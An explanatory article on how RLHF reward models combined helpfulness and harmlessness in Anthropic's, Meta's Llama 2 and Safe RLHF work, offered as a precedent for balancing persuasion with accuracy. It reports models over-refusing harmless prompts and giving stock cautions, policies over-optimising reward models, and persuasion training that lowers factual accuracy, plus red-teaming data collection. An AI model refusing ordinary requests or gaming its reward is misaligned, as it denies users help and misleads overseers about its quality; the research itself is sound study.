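# Helpfulness and Harmlessness Training as a Precedent for Balancing Persuasion and Accuracy in Language Models

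## What does it mean to train a language model on two competing goals?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it further to turn it into a chat assistant, and one well-established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's replies, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chat model to write replies that get a high predicted score. Because training relies on this score, developers who want two qualities at once have to decide how it should treat cases where the two conflict.

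Two competing goals can favor different replies to the same request. In an example from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to become a serial killer. One reply gives a complete, well-organized answer, and another refuses and mentions the legal risks. Raters should pick the full answer if they judge only helpfulness and the refusal if they judge only harmlessness. Persuasion and accuracy can conflict in a similar way. When a campaigner asks a model to win over a voter, the most convincing reply may be full of factual claims and figures, some of them false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

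Developers faced the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness before the one between persuasion and accuracy. In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic, Meta (with Llama 2-Chat) and a group at Peking University (with Safe RLHF) each trained a chat model to be both helpful and harmless, and each combined the two goals differently. In the persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to persuade and measured their accuracy, but did not reward it. Whether the earlier work can guide developers who want a model to be both persuasive and accurate depends partly on the training methods, which are largely the same for both problems, and partly on what the measures of each goal capture.

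### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The term RLHF once covered nearly all training after a model's first pass over raw text. Lambert now describes it as one part of that training, alongside imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable solutions.

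*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic project in which crowdworkers wrote messages to a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose one. Two replies to the same prompt, with a label marking the one the rater preferred, form a preference pair.

A reward model (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model) is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its reply. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that every item in a contest has a hidden positive strength and wins in proportion to it: if A has strength $p_A$ and B has strength $p_B$, a judge prefers A with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, gives

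$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, so raters should prefer A about 73 times in 100. A difference of 3 gives about 95 in 100, and equal scores give an even split. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so it is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

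Only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction. As Lambert points out, adding 100 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged. A raw score of 2 therefore does not mean that a reply is good or safe in any absolute sense, and a developer who wants to set a limit ("no more harmful than this") needs further information about where the boundary lies.

The same arithmetic shows the problem with using one set of labels for two goals. If half the raters judge the two replies to the serial-killer question on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and nobody records which, the best-fitting probability is 50 per cent, the score gap is zero, and the reward does not favour either reply. If seven raters in ten judge on helpfulness, the gap is $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, in favour of the dangerous reply. The mix of raters then sets the balance between the goals without anyone choosing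 it. This case is idealised, but it gives a good reason to collect the two judgements separately, as Bai and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both did.

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the language model, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable. This cycle repeats over many prompts. Anthropic used 137,000 prompts from its collected data and another 369,000 that a language model wrote.

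A reward model only approximates what raters would choose. Bai and colleagues tested how far it can be trusted by splitting their comparisons in half, fitting one reward model to each half, and training policies against only one of the two. The two reward models gave the policy's replies similar scores up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores, which suggests that the policy had begun to fit that model's quirks. This is called over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

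A common safeguard is the KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)$ over the policy's own replies $y$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows large when the policy favours replies that the starting model would hardly ever produce. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically stayed below 0.1 of a point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.1 moves a preference from 50 to 52.5 per cent. They suspected that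 the penalty was unnecessary.

A heavier penalty weight keeps the trained model closer to the starting model. Lambert derives the exact policy that maximises the penalised reward. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reply's score and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the starting model is equally likely to write two replies whose scores differ by one point, a weight of 1 makes the better-scoring reply 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a weight of 0.5 makes it 7.4 times as likely. The formula has no term for qualities that the score leaves out. If the reward measures only persuasion, accuracy persists to the extent that the starting model had it and that high-scoring replies happen to share it.

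Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict how far a conversation would shift a person's belief. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they used this reward model at each turn to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. For this kind of selection, Bai and colleagues cite the logarithm of the number of candidates as a simple estimate of the divergence, which is about 2.5 for 12 candidates. This is weak optimization, and full reinforcement learning against the same reward model might move both persuasion and accuracy much further.

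### What the studies measure

Bai and colleagues avoided defining helpfulness. They asked crowdworkers to hold conversations in which they sought help, choose the more helpful and honest reply, and otherwise use their own intuitions. They also told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", so honesty entered the project as part of helpfulness. Intuitions varied, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' labels only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Dai and colleagues treated the reply that better addressed the prompt as the more helpful one.

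For harmlessness, Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two replies, so the other became the preferred reply for training. Dai and colleagues had annotators first label each reply safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The annotators then separately ranked pairs of replies on harmlessness, ignoring helpfulness.

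Persuasion, by contrast, is measured by its effect on people's opinions. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, UK adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for a given position, and rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between these people and a control group that had no such conversation. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 11.76 points immediately after the chat. One month after a first experiment with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial effect remained.

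In the same study, accuracy is the share of a model's checkable claims that a fact-checker, itself a language model with web search, rated above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional human fact-checkers, which is close enough for comparing averages but hardly for trusting every verdict. Across all the experiments, 81 per cent of claims passed. Because accuracy is a share, a reply with 20 true claims out of 25 scores the same as one with four out of five, although it contains five false claims rather than one.

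These projects measured helpfulness and harmlessness as a rater's opinions of a reply. Persuasion is an effect on the reader, who may not approve of it or even notice it, and accuracy depends on evidence from outside the conversation. A comparison between the two conflicts has to account for this difference.

Accuracy also differs from honesty, though people often confuse the two. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a system as truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but honesty alone does not guarantee truthfulness. For example, a model that believes a wrong unemployment figure and repeats it is honest but inaccurate.

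*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses this distinction to measure honesty in language models. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to take it as true, and it treats a model as holding a belief when the model's responses about it are consistent. Its "accuracy" compares the model's belief with the facts, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compare the model's statements with the facts, which is nearer to truthfulness in the 2021 sense. Researchers cannot always establish what a model believes. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. A fall in accuracy under persuasion training is therefore evidence that the model says more false things, but it does not by itself show that the model has started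 to lie.

### The frontier between two goals

Every model that a developer could train can be plotted on a graph with persuasion on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that shifts opinion by 7 points with 80 per cent of its claims true is a worse choice than one that shifts it by 8 points with 85 per cent true, because it is worse on both goals. The models that no other model beats in this way form the Pareto frontier, the set of results in which neither goal can improve unless the other gets worse.

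The frontier matters because two existing models can show a trade-off that the goals themselves don't require. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that one model reaches 8 points of persuasion at 85 per cent accuracy and another reaches 11 points at 75 per cent. If better data or a different reward could produce a model with 11 points at 85 per cent, both existing models lie inside the frontier, and the trade-off between them comes from how they were trained. Experiments only measure models that people have built, so the true position of the frontier stays uncertain.

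Together, the three early projects provide three ways to steer a model towards a point on such a graph. The first is to train on a weighted sum of the two scores, with a fixed weight. The second is a gate, which uses one score or the other as the reward, depending on the prompt or on whether a score falls below a threshold. The third is a constraint, which keeps one quantity within a limit while training maximises the other.

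The precedent could most directly offer a method. All three devices operate on numbers, whatever the numbers represent, so a developer with a usable accuracy score could replace the harmlessness score with it. This is an inference from the mathematics, since none of the three projects trained a model to persuade.

Predicting how severe the conflict will be requires a closer analogy. If helpfulness and harmlessness proved easier to reconcile than they first appeared, the same might be true of persuasion and accuracy, but only if the two conflicts have similar causes. The differences in measurement give some reason to doubt that they do.

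The precedent may be most useful as a warning about side effects. Bai and colleagues report that many of their early policies responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as advice to seek therapy, which they attribute to over-optimising for harmlessness. A reward for accuracy could similarly encourage vague replies, because a reply with no checkable claims cannot contain a false one. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded conversations with no checkable claims when they computed each model's accuracy, so vague replies of this kind would not lower a model's score on their measure.

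## How did Anthropic train one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness?

Of the three methods for combining goals, Anthropic's is closest to the weighted sum, though the researchers never added two scores together. Bai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a single reward model on both sets. They set no rule for how much harm should count against help, so the balance depended on the data, which also caused much of the trouble that followed.

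### Two datasets that move in opposite directions

For the helpfulness dataset, crowdworkers asked a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for help with questions, documents and plans, and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For the red-teaming dataset, they attacked the model to expose its faults and chose the more harmful reply. For example, Anthropic suggested that its regular workers thank the model for advice it had supposedly given the day before on getting away with a bank robbery, and then ask for more.

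Anthropic first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, with about four comparisons in a typical conversation. It then collected 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons using models that wrote several candidate replies and kept the one an early reward model scored highest. Another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, and no red-teaming ones, came from models already trained with RLHF. In total, helpfulness comparisons outnumber red-teaming ones by about 2.7 to 1.

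The reply a worker chose also became the one the conversation continued from. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. A few turns into a red-teaming conversation, the assistant had often already gone along with the worker, and the next pair of replies to choose from continued from there.

Bai and colleagues chose this design to find out how far people could push the model, which mattered for other research at Anthropic. Early versions of the task had asked workers to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply, but some found this confusing, and errors were common. The researchers still came to regret their choice for training, and they advised others to collect data in which workers move the conversation in the better direction.

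### Why accuracy fell below chance

The researchers trained reward models on eleven mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data to measure how much the two kinds of judgement conflict. The mixtures ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10 per cent, and each contained 42,000 comparisons, so no model had more data than another. The researchers then tested each model on held-out comparisons of both kinds. A reward model trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other.

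Random guessing between two replies is right half the time, so a reward model trained only on helpfulness should score about 50 per cent on harmlessness comparisons if the two qualities are unrelated. A score of 30 per cent would mean that the model had learned something related to harmlessness but tended to prefer the more harmful reply. Reversing all its choices would then give 70 per cent accuracy.

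A simple formula makes the same point. Let $a$ be the share of test pairs in which the reward model picks the more helpful reply, and let $q$ be the share in which the more helpful reply is also the less harmful one. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the pairs, its accuracy on harmlessness is

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

When $q$ is 0.5, the result is 0.5 however well the model judges helpfulness. With hypothetical values of 0.2 for $q$ and 0.9 for $a$, the result is 0.26, and it would be even lower if the model judged helpfulness better. Accuracy far below chance therefore means that the two labels usually favor different replies.

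Despite this conflict, a single reward model can still learn from both kinds of label because they came from different conversations. Workers did not label the same reply better for helpfulness and worse for harmlessness on the same prompt. The conflict appears when a model trained on only one dataset is applied to the other. A helpfulness-only model favours full answers even for a would-be bank robber, while a harmlessness-only model favours refusals even for someone who wants a recipe. A model trained on both datasets can satisfy nearly all the labels by favouring full answers for ordinary requests and refusals for harmful ones.

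Bai and colleagues suggest that their mixed reward models do something like classifying the conversation first and then scoring the reply by the standard that fits. If so, the models learned which standard to apply from examples rather than from a developer's rule. The researchers offered this as a conceptual picture and did not look inside the models to confirm it.

### What larger models did better

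Their main evidence for the suggestion is that larger reward models handled mixed data better. For these models, average accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness tests rose steeply as soon as the mixture included some of both kinds of data, then stayed fairly flat across the middle of the range. Smaller models' accuracy had a distinct peak, so the exact proportions mattered more for them. A larger model is presumably better at telling a reasonable request from a harmful one, and a model that can do this reliably has less need to trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

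A second experiment varied the weight on each kind of error and left the data alone. The training loss became

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}},$$

where $\lambda$ took the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. This is a weighted sum, but of the reward model's errors during fitting, and the finished model still produces a single score. (The symbol $\lambda$ has nothing to do here with the KL penalty.) Raising the weight from 1 to 10 cost the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, 7.4 percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. The 52-billion-parameter model lost only 1.5 points.

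Average accuracy on the two tests was higher with a weight of 2 or 3 than with a weight of 1. This may reflect the mix of data. Most of the paper's experiments used the first two rounds of data collection, which together contain about 2.2 helpfulness comparisons for each harmlessness comparison, so a weight near 2 gives the two kinds roughly equal influence.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's published data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. They built the reward models on open language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and tested them on other researchers' benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on three sets of paired replies, where random guessing would score 50.

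| Reward model trained on | Dangerous requests, refusal is right | Harmful prompts, refusal is right | Safe but alarming prompts, answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.2 | 11.5 | 91.4 |
| Harmlessness only | 95.8 | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| Both | 41.6 | 86.1 | 63.9 |

The first two rows reproduce the 2022 result in an extreme form. On dangerous requests, the helpfulness-only models preferred the refusal in about one of every 450 pairs. Training on both kinds of data recovered most of the lost accuracy on the harmful prompts in the second column, but on dangerous requests the mixed models still preferred the refusal less than half the time.

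Mixing also lowered scores less in larger models in one of the two model families that Tanwar and Atanasova used. On held-out parts of Anthropic's data, the smallest SmolLM2 model with mixed training scored about 6 points below the average of its two specialised versions, the middle one about 4 and the largest about 1. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend, and its largest model scored about 6 points lower, though results varied widely between training runs. The comparison supports the earlier finding about size but does not settle it.

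They also looked for the conflict inside the models. In each specialised model, they identified the 10 per cent of neurons (internal units) most active on that model's own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to either goal lowered accuracy by little more than a point at most.

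The researchers then copied activity from the specialised models into the shared neurons of the mixed model. On the harmlessness tests, activity from the helpfulness model and activity from the harmlessness model tended to move accuracy in opposite directions. The helpfulness tests showed no clear pattern. These small models do not seem to keep the two standards separate, although a strict version of classify-then-score might suggest that they would. The experiment could not show whether a much larger model separates them better.

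The tension also persists among stronger models. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that strong models that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, and vice versa. But rankings don't show the size of the differences, so a model could rank near the bottom of a strong group while scoring only slightly worse than the others.

### How the policy became too cautious

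Even with reasonable accuracy on both kinds of comparison, the early policies were overly cautious and gave stock advice to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues traced this to uneven training on the two goals. They followed a 52-billion-parameter policy through training and scored its replies to red-teaming prompts and helpfulness prompts separately. Its replies to red-teaming prompts reached the upper tail of the scores found in the red-teaming data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well within the usual range. The policy had over-optimised harmlessness while it still had plenty to learn about helpfulness.

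Refusing is an easier skill than helping. The policy can score very well on almost any red-teaming prompt just by recognising it and replying "I can't answer that". A helpful reply has to be different for every request, and often needs knowledge and several steps of reasoning.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that harmful requests in these data are easy to recognise. The researchers measured how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts, without using any harmful examples. With the best model and layer, a random red-teaming prompt scored as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85 per cent of the time. Adding ten harmful examples raised that to 94 per cent for the largest model and gave 86 per cent for a 13-million-parameter model.

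Some of that ease may come from the subject matter. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited the published dataset and found that the helpfulness conversations were often about cooking, history or holidays, while the red-teaming ones tended to involve slurs and crime. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming conversations, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness ones. A model can therefore tell the two kinds of conversation apart by topic and vocabulary without learning what makes a request harmful.

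That shortcut produces false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it looks harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on the dataset and measured how often they refused safe prompts. All three refused about 0.1 per cent when trained on the helpfulness data alone. Training on the full dataset raised the rates to 16, 26 and 34 per cent, with the highest rate in a version of GPT-2. That version refused 92 per cent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20 per cent of those that mentioned older people.

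The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches replies from a model that is merely confused. They also trained on the preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. The experiment shows what models can learn from the data, but Anthropic's much larger policies may have learned it to a different degree.

A policy might extend its caution to questions that are only slightly sensitive because doing so can raise its average reward. Suppose that a stock warning raises the reward by 3 points when the prompt is harmful and lowers it by 1 point when the prompt is harmless (the numbers are invented). For a type of prompt that is harmful with probability $p$, the warning raises the average reward if $3p > 1-p$, or when $p$ is above 25 per cent. If 30 per cent of such prompts are harmful, the policy gets more reward on average by warning everyone,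 although most of the people asking meant no harm.

### The missing "hostage negotiator"

More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. If a flat refusal already counts as the least harmful reply, a policy that has learned to refuse has no better reply to learn. Bai and colleagues wanted a more useful model, which they called a "hostage negotiator", that would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it.

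Anthropic's dataset contained few examples of an assistant responding well to a harmful request, because workers kept choosing the more harmful reply, which steered conversations away from such responses. After the first turn, the comparisons trained the reward model to recognize which of two poor replies was worse, but gave it little information about what a skilled reply would look like. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model can fit such pairs well without having seen a good reply.

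Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred replies in the harmlessness data, roughly a tenth of the total. Only 11.8 per cent were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm and gave advice. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model failed, for instance by producing nonsense, repeating the question or claiming not to understand it. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so the exact shares could shift with other readers, but even a generous correction would leave acceptable replies in the minority.

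Anthropic's finished model still seems to give some replies like those failed ones. The researchers tested their best helpful and harmless model on a set of sensitive questions, generated 17 replies to each, and printed the one their reward model ranked in the middle. The model gave a full and sympathetic answer to a person who asked what to do if they thought they had HIV. When someone asked what to do if they no longer wanted to live, it said it didn't understand and asked for clarification. It gave much the same reply to someone who asked why their aunt tied them to the radiator. The last two replies are harmless by the standard of the red-teaming data, since they contain nothing offensive or dangerous, but they fail people who may urgently need help.

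### A partial fix

The researchers responded by including a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The earlier arithmetic shows how this could work. If 30 per cent of the prompts of some type are harmful and the number of harmless ones doubles, the harmful share falls to about 18 per cent. That is below the 25 per cent threshold for a blanket warning to be the better strategy, so the policy now gets more reward by answering. The change affects how often the policy refuses but doesn't improve the refusals, because the reward model still hasn't learned what a good reply to a harmful request looks like.

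Bai and colleagues called the problem only partially resolved. In their final round of training, the policy did not seem to get better at telling the less harmful reply from the more harmful one, and they suspected this was due to the large share of helpfulness prompts. For the longer term, they planned to have workers choose the best available reply to a harmful request. The annotation rule in *RMB* similarly affects how reward models are judged, because it gives the higher score to whichever of two equally harmless replies offers more guidance. Anthropic returned to the problem later in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which took its harmlessness feedback from an AI model.

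Even with these faults, the combined training did much of what Anthropic wanted. Crowdworkers found the helpfulness-only models far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour, while the models trained on both goals were much less harmful and still very helpful. When workers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred the helpfulness-only models, so training for harmlessness made the models less helpful. This effect seems to depend on the prompts. When workers compared the models' replies with those of professional writers, on mostly non-adversarial prompts, they preferred the combined model to the writers 56 per cent of the time and the helpfulness-only model 51 per cent. The researchers attributed the reversal to the writers' prompts, which differed from crowdworkers' usual conversations.

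### Summarisation as a contrast

Helpfulness and harmlessness might have conflicted simply because a reward model struggles to learn any two things at once. Bai and colleagues tested this with an existing dataset in which people had compared summaries. They recast each item as a conversation in which a user asks for a summary. They trained some reward models on summaries, some on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, and some on everything together. The large models trained on everything did as well on each kind of comparison as the specialised ones.

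The researchers concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is relatively unusual. Their success with mixed data has two possible explanations. The reward model may have learned a separate standard for summarisation requests, which are easy to recognise, or the standards may already agree, since a clear and faithful summary is also a helpful reply. The result does not show which is right. The difference matters for persuasion and accuracy because both goals apply to the same reply when a campaigner asks for a persuasive message, so a reward model cannot avoid a conflict by sorting prompts into two groups.

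A developer could use Anthropic's single-goal test to check whether persuasion and accuracy conflict. They would train a reward model on persuasion alone, then use it to score pairs of replies that differ in accuracy. If the more accurate reply scored higher about 50 per cent of the time, that would suggest that the two goals are largely unrelated and that rewarding both might sacrifice little of either. If the less accurate reply scored higher most of the time, rewarding persuasion alone would favour false claims.

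## How did Llama 2 choose between its two reward models?

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) cites Anthropic's evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Because of this conflict, the developers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety (their term for harmlessness), and used a gate to determine which score to use.

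*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* argues that a single reward model must both pick the better reply and recognise adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke bad behaviour. With two reward models, the developers move much of the work of recognising these prompts into a rule that they write and can inspect and change.

### Separate labels for safety

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two replies from different versions of the model. They judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines. For safety, they tried to provoke unsafe behaviour and then chose the safer reply, whereas Anthropic's workers had chosen the more harmful one. Under Meta's guidelines, a good reply to a risky prompt deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks and offers further information if possible. This is close to the "hostage negotiator" behaviour that Anthropic's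 data lacked.

For each safety comparison, annotators also recorded whether each reply was safe. In 18 per cent of the comparisons, the preferred reply was safe and the other was unsafe. Both replies were safe in 47 per cent and both were unsafe in 35 per cent. Meta left out every pair in which the preferred reply was unsafe and the other safe, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer reply.

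Meta also used these labels to draw the boundary between safe and unsafe replies that a threshold requires, since preference pairs alone don't provide one. It added a term to the safety model's training that taught the model to separate the two. The share of unsafe replies scoring below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 73 to 90.4 per cent. Accuracy on preference pairs rose only slightly, from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent.

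Annotators also recorded how much better the preferred reply was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta used this in the loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the margin $m$ is larger for clearer preferences. In one version Meta tested, $m$ was 3 for the clearest pairs and 0 for the closest. If the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. That version raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent.

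### Why the two models scored so alike

Meta trained both reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of its safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model learned from Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness comparisons making up 10 per cent of the mix. Those helpfulness comparisons were especially useful for pairs in which both replies were safe.

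The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the annotators. The clearest pairs are those in which the annotator rated one reply significantly better.

| Reward model | Safety test, all pairs | Safety test, clearest pairs | Helpfulness test, all pairs | Helpfulness test, clearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5 | 94.3 | 56.2 | 64.6 |
| Helpfulness | 62.8 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 80.7 |

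On the safety test, Meta's helpfulness model trailed the safety model by only 1.7 points, whereas Anthropic's helpfulness-only models had scored far below chance on harmlessness. Meta's helpfulness model had trained on safety comparisons, which alone could explain much of the difference, so the small gap may not mean that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness had disappeared. The conflict still appeared in SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model that Meta tested for comparison. It was right on 66.8 per cent of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but only 34.2 per cent of its harmlessness pairs. Meta's helpfulness model got 71 per cent of the harmlessness pairs right.

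The makeup of the test also narrows the gap. The safety model was right on 94.3 per cent of pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, but on only 56.9 per cent of pairs with two safe replies and 59.9 per cent of pairs with two unsafe ones. If the test has the same mix of pairs as the full dataset, these figures average to 64.7 per cent, very close to the reported 64.5. With that mix, more than four-fifths of the pairs have two safe or two unsafe replies, so even a perfect score on the rest would raise the model's average by only about one point.

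The two reward models can still give the same reply very different scores. When someone asked how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, one reply explained the steps and noted that such schemes are illegal. It scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Another user wanted to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the chat model refused. That reply scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Touvron and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the tension, so the examples don't show how common such differences are.

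### How the gate works

For the first four versions trained with RLHF, Meta had the model write several replies to each prompt and trained it further on the one with the highest score. It then added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The reward for PPO starts with the gate:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

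Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Before training, Meta tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe replies. The reward is the safety score if the prompt has a tag or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

The logit, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, then converts the score $s$ from between 0 and 1 back to a scale with no limits. Next, whitening subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. This keeps training stable and prevents the KL penalty, which comes next, from being far too strong or too weak.

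Three invented replies show how the rule works. For simplicity, the last column is calculated as if they were the whole batch, although Meta used batches of 512.

| Reply | Risk tag on prompt | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used | After logit | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear bread recipe | No | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.14 |
| Tips for picking a neighbour's lock | No | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.29 |
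| A full answer about sleeping pill doses | Yes | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

The recipe and the answer about pills are equally helpful, but the answer about pills gets a much lower reward because its prompt has a tag. A refusal with a safety score of 0.95 would get a higher reward than either, however unhelpful it was. On tagged prompts, the policy gains from being useful only when the safety model gives the more useful reply a higher score. When both replies were safe, that model's scores matched annotators' preferences only 56.9 per cent of the time, so they are a weak guide to how to refuse well.

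The threshold also makes the reward jump suddenly. Suppose the lock-picking reply has a safety score of 0.14, and a small change of wording raises it to 0.16. The reward goes from 0.14 to 0.95, and any further gain in safety adds nothing. A weighted sum of the two scores would rise only slightly after the same change. The gate therefore strongly rewards the policy for getting just above the threshold on untagged prompts, and a gate that used an accuracy score would do the same.

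### What the threshold misses

Meta reports that the 0.15 threshold has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on its safety test. This means that 89 per cent of the replies below the threshold are unsafe, and that the threshold catches 55 per cent of all unsafe replies. In a test set with 1,000 unsafe replies, it would miss 450 and wrongly flag about 70 safe ones.

The risk tag can also catch some of the 450 unsafe replies that the threshold misses, because the reward for any reply to a tagged prompt is its safety score. An unsafe reply is rewarded for helpfulness only if its safety score is at least 0.15 and its prompt has no tag. The reply about Ponzi schemes would earn its helpfulness score of 0.98 on an untagged prompt, but its safety score of 0.21 on a tagged one. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch about 90 per cent of unsafe replies, but would presumably also flag more safe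 ones.

False alarms could make up a larger share of flagged replies on ordinary prompts than in the safety test. If the test has the same mix of labels as the full dataset, about 44 per cent of its replies are unsafe, and the threshold wrongly flags about 5 per cent of the safe ones. At the same error rates, if only one reply in 100 were unsafe, there would be about nine false alarms for every correct flag. The threshold probably flags a smaller share of safe replies on ordinary prompts, since few harmless replies to harmless questions look dangerous. But each false alarm replaces a good reply's reward with a low safety score, which could teach the policy to avoid such replies.

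The gate can also discourage false refusals if the prompts are tagged correctly. In one of Meta's experiments, a model was asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, and it replied with a lecture on sexual safety. The lecture scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. The gate would assign it 0.07 on an untagged prompt and 0.92 on a tagged one. The tags exist only during training, so the finished model has to identify risky prompts without them.

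Meta also used the safety score to choose between replies in another part of training. It placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, collected the more cautious reply, and trained the model to give that reply without the instruction. This caused more false refusals on ordinary prompts, so Meta limited it to adversarial ones. Even then, it kept the cautious reply only if the safety model scored it higher than the original.

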